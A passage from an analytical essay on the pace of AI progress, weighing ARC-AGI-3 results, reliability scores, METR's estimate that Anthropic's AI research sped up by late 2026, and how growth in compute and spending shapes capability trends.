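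The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed ARC-AGI-3, partly agrees. It cautions that saturating the test does not prove that a system is AGI, because the games are closed puzzles that behave the same way every time. But its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra a meaningful step change. Astra needed fewer moves than a typical person on 96% of the levels, so it did not win simply by trying every possibility.

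Marcus is right that Astra's scores don't establish that it is general. But a system could be far from AGI and still improve at a steady or increasing rate, so his objection leaves open how fast AI is improving.

His older complaint about reliability is more relevant to the trend. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, but it has too few suitable tasks to measure the 99% horizon. OpenAI's data give some reason to doubt that expectation. Companies have begun to publish stricter scores, such as the share of questions a model gets right on every one of several attempts. In a test of analysing spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. One score can't show a trend, but repeating the test over several generations of models would show whether reliability is improving.

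In response to lists of things AI cannot do, Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure is evidence about one model on one date, whereas a demonstrated ability lasts because later models add to it. They acknowledge that the trend could still stop. Their argument works well against a sceptic who cites a failure from 2024, but less well when every new model fails in the same way, as has happened so far with learning on the job.

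### Has progress sped up at Anthropic?

The strongest recent evidence that progress is meeting less resistance is METR's estimate that by October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At Anthropic's invitation, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data to check Anthropic's August 2026 claim that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that the estimate applies to abilities that are easy to measure.

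The main public evidence is a chart of Anthropic's capabilities index, which includes three models that were better than anything the company had released. The line becomes about 1.9 times as steep around October 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress continuing at the same rate as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. A forum commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. Some acceleration therefore seems likely, but its size depends on how the line is fitted.

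The cause is also disputed. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, and rules out additional compute as the explanation. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

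Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot settle this. If AI assistance had doubled the pace at every leading company, we would expect OpenAI's internal index to show it too. The commenter's chart shows Anthropic's recent trend at 29 points a year, while OpenAI reports 16.4 for itself. The two indices may not use the same scale, but OpenAI's figure is close to the long-running public trend, and OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily.

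### Steady progress on growing inputs

Even a perfectly measured trend would depend on both how hard the remaining barriers are and how much effort goes into them. The Epoch Capabilities Index could therefore rise in a straight line while the barriers get harder, if effort rises too, as in the example of the ten barriers.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If the index rises by 15 points in that time, each point takes about 17% more effective compute than the one before. Progress looks steady only because companies have increased their inputs this quickly.

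If spending levels off, and better chips and algorithms alone increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year, the index will rise by about 10 points a year instead of 15, assuming each point still takes 17% more effective compute than the last. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, horizons on tasks like METR's would double every six months instead of every four, even though the barriers would be no harder than on the old trend.

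Index points are an arbitrary unit, so the 17% figure should not be read as a natural measure of difficulty. One more point might make a model barely better at exam questions, or it might make the model just reliable enough for a company to use. El Louadi's claim that companies have used enormous inputs to make progress is better supported, but he cannot determine from MMLU how much each additional improvement is worth.

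A new method can also change a trend. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, are a better explanation for the index's steeper rise after April of that year than a sudden increase in compute. Such an increase is unlikely because training compute for leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, which suggested to them that other clever techniques remained to be discovered.

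But the new method's inputs have grown too. Companies rapidly increased the compute for reasoning training, and the models also use more compute on each question. Spending on agents has risen steeply as well. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, up 62% from September. That money pays for more tasks, more attempts at each task and longer thinking, so part of the recent improvement on long tasks may come from spending more on them.

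A period of much slower growth in inputs would help separate the difficulty of the barriers from the effort spent on them. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to show up in the index. Suppose compute growth fell by half for a year or two. If the index still rose by 15 points a year, either the remaining barriers were easier than the old trend implied or researchers had found better methods. If it rose by only 7 or 8 points a year, the earlier pace had depended on growing budgets.
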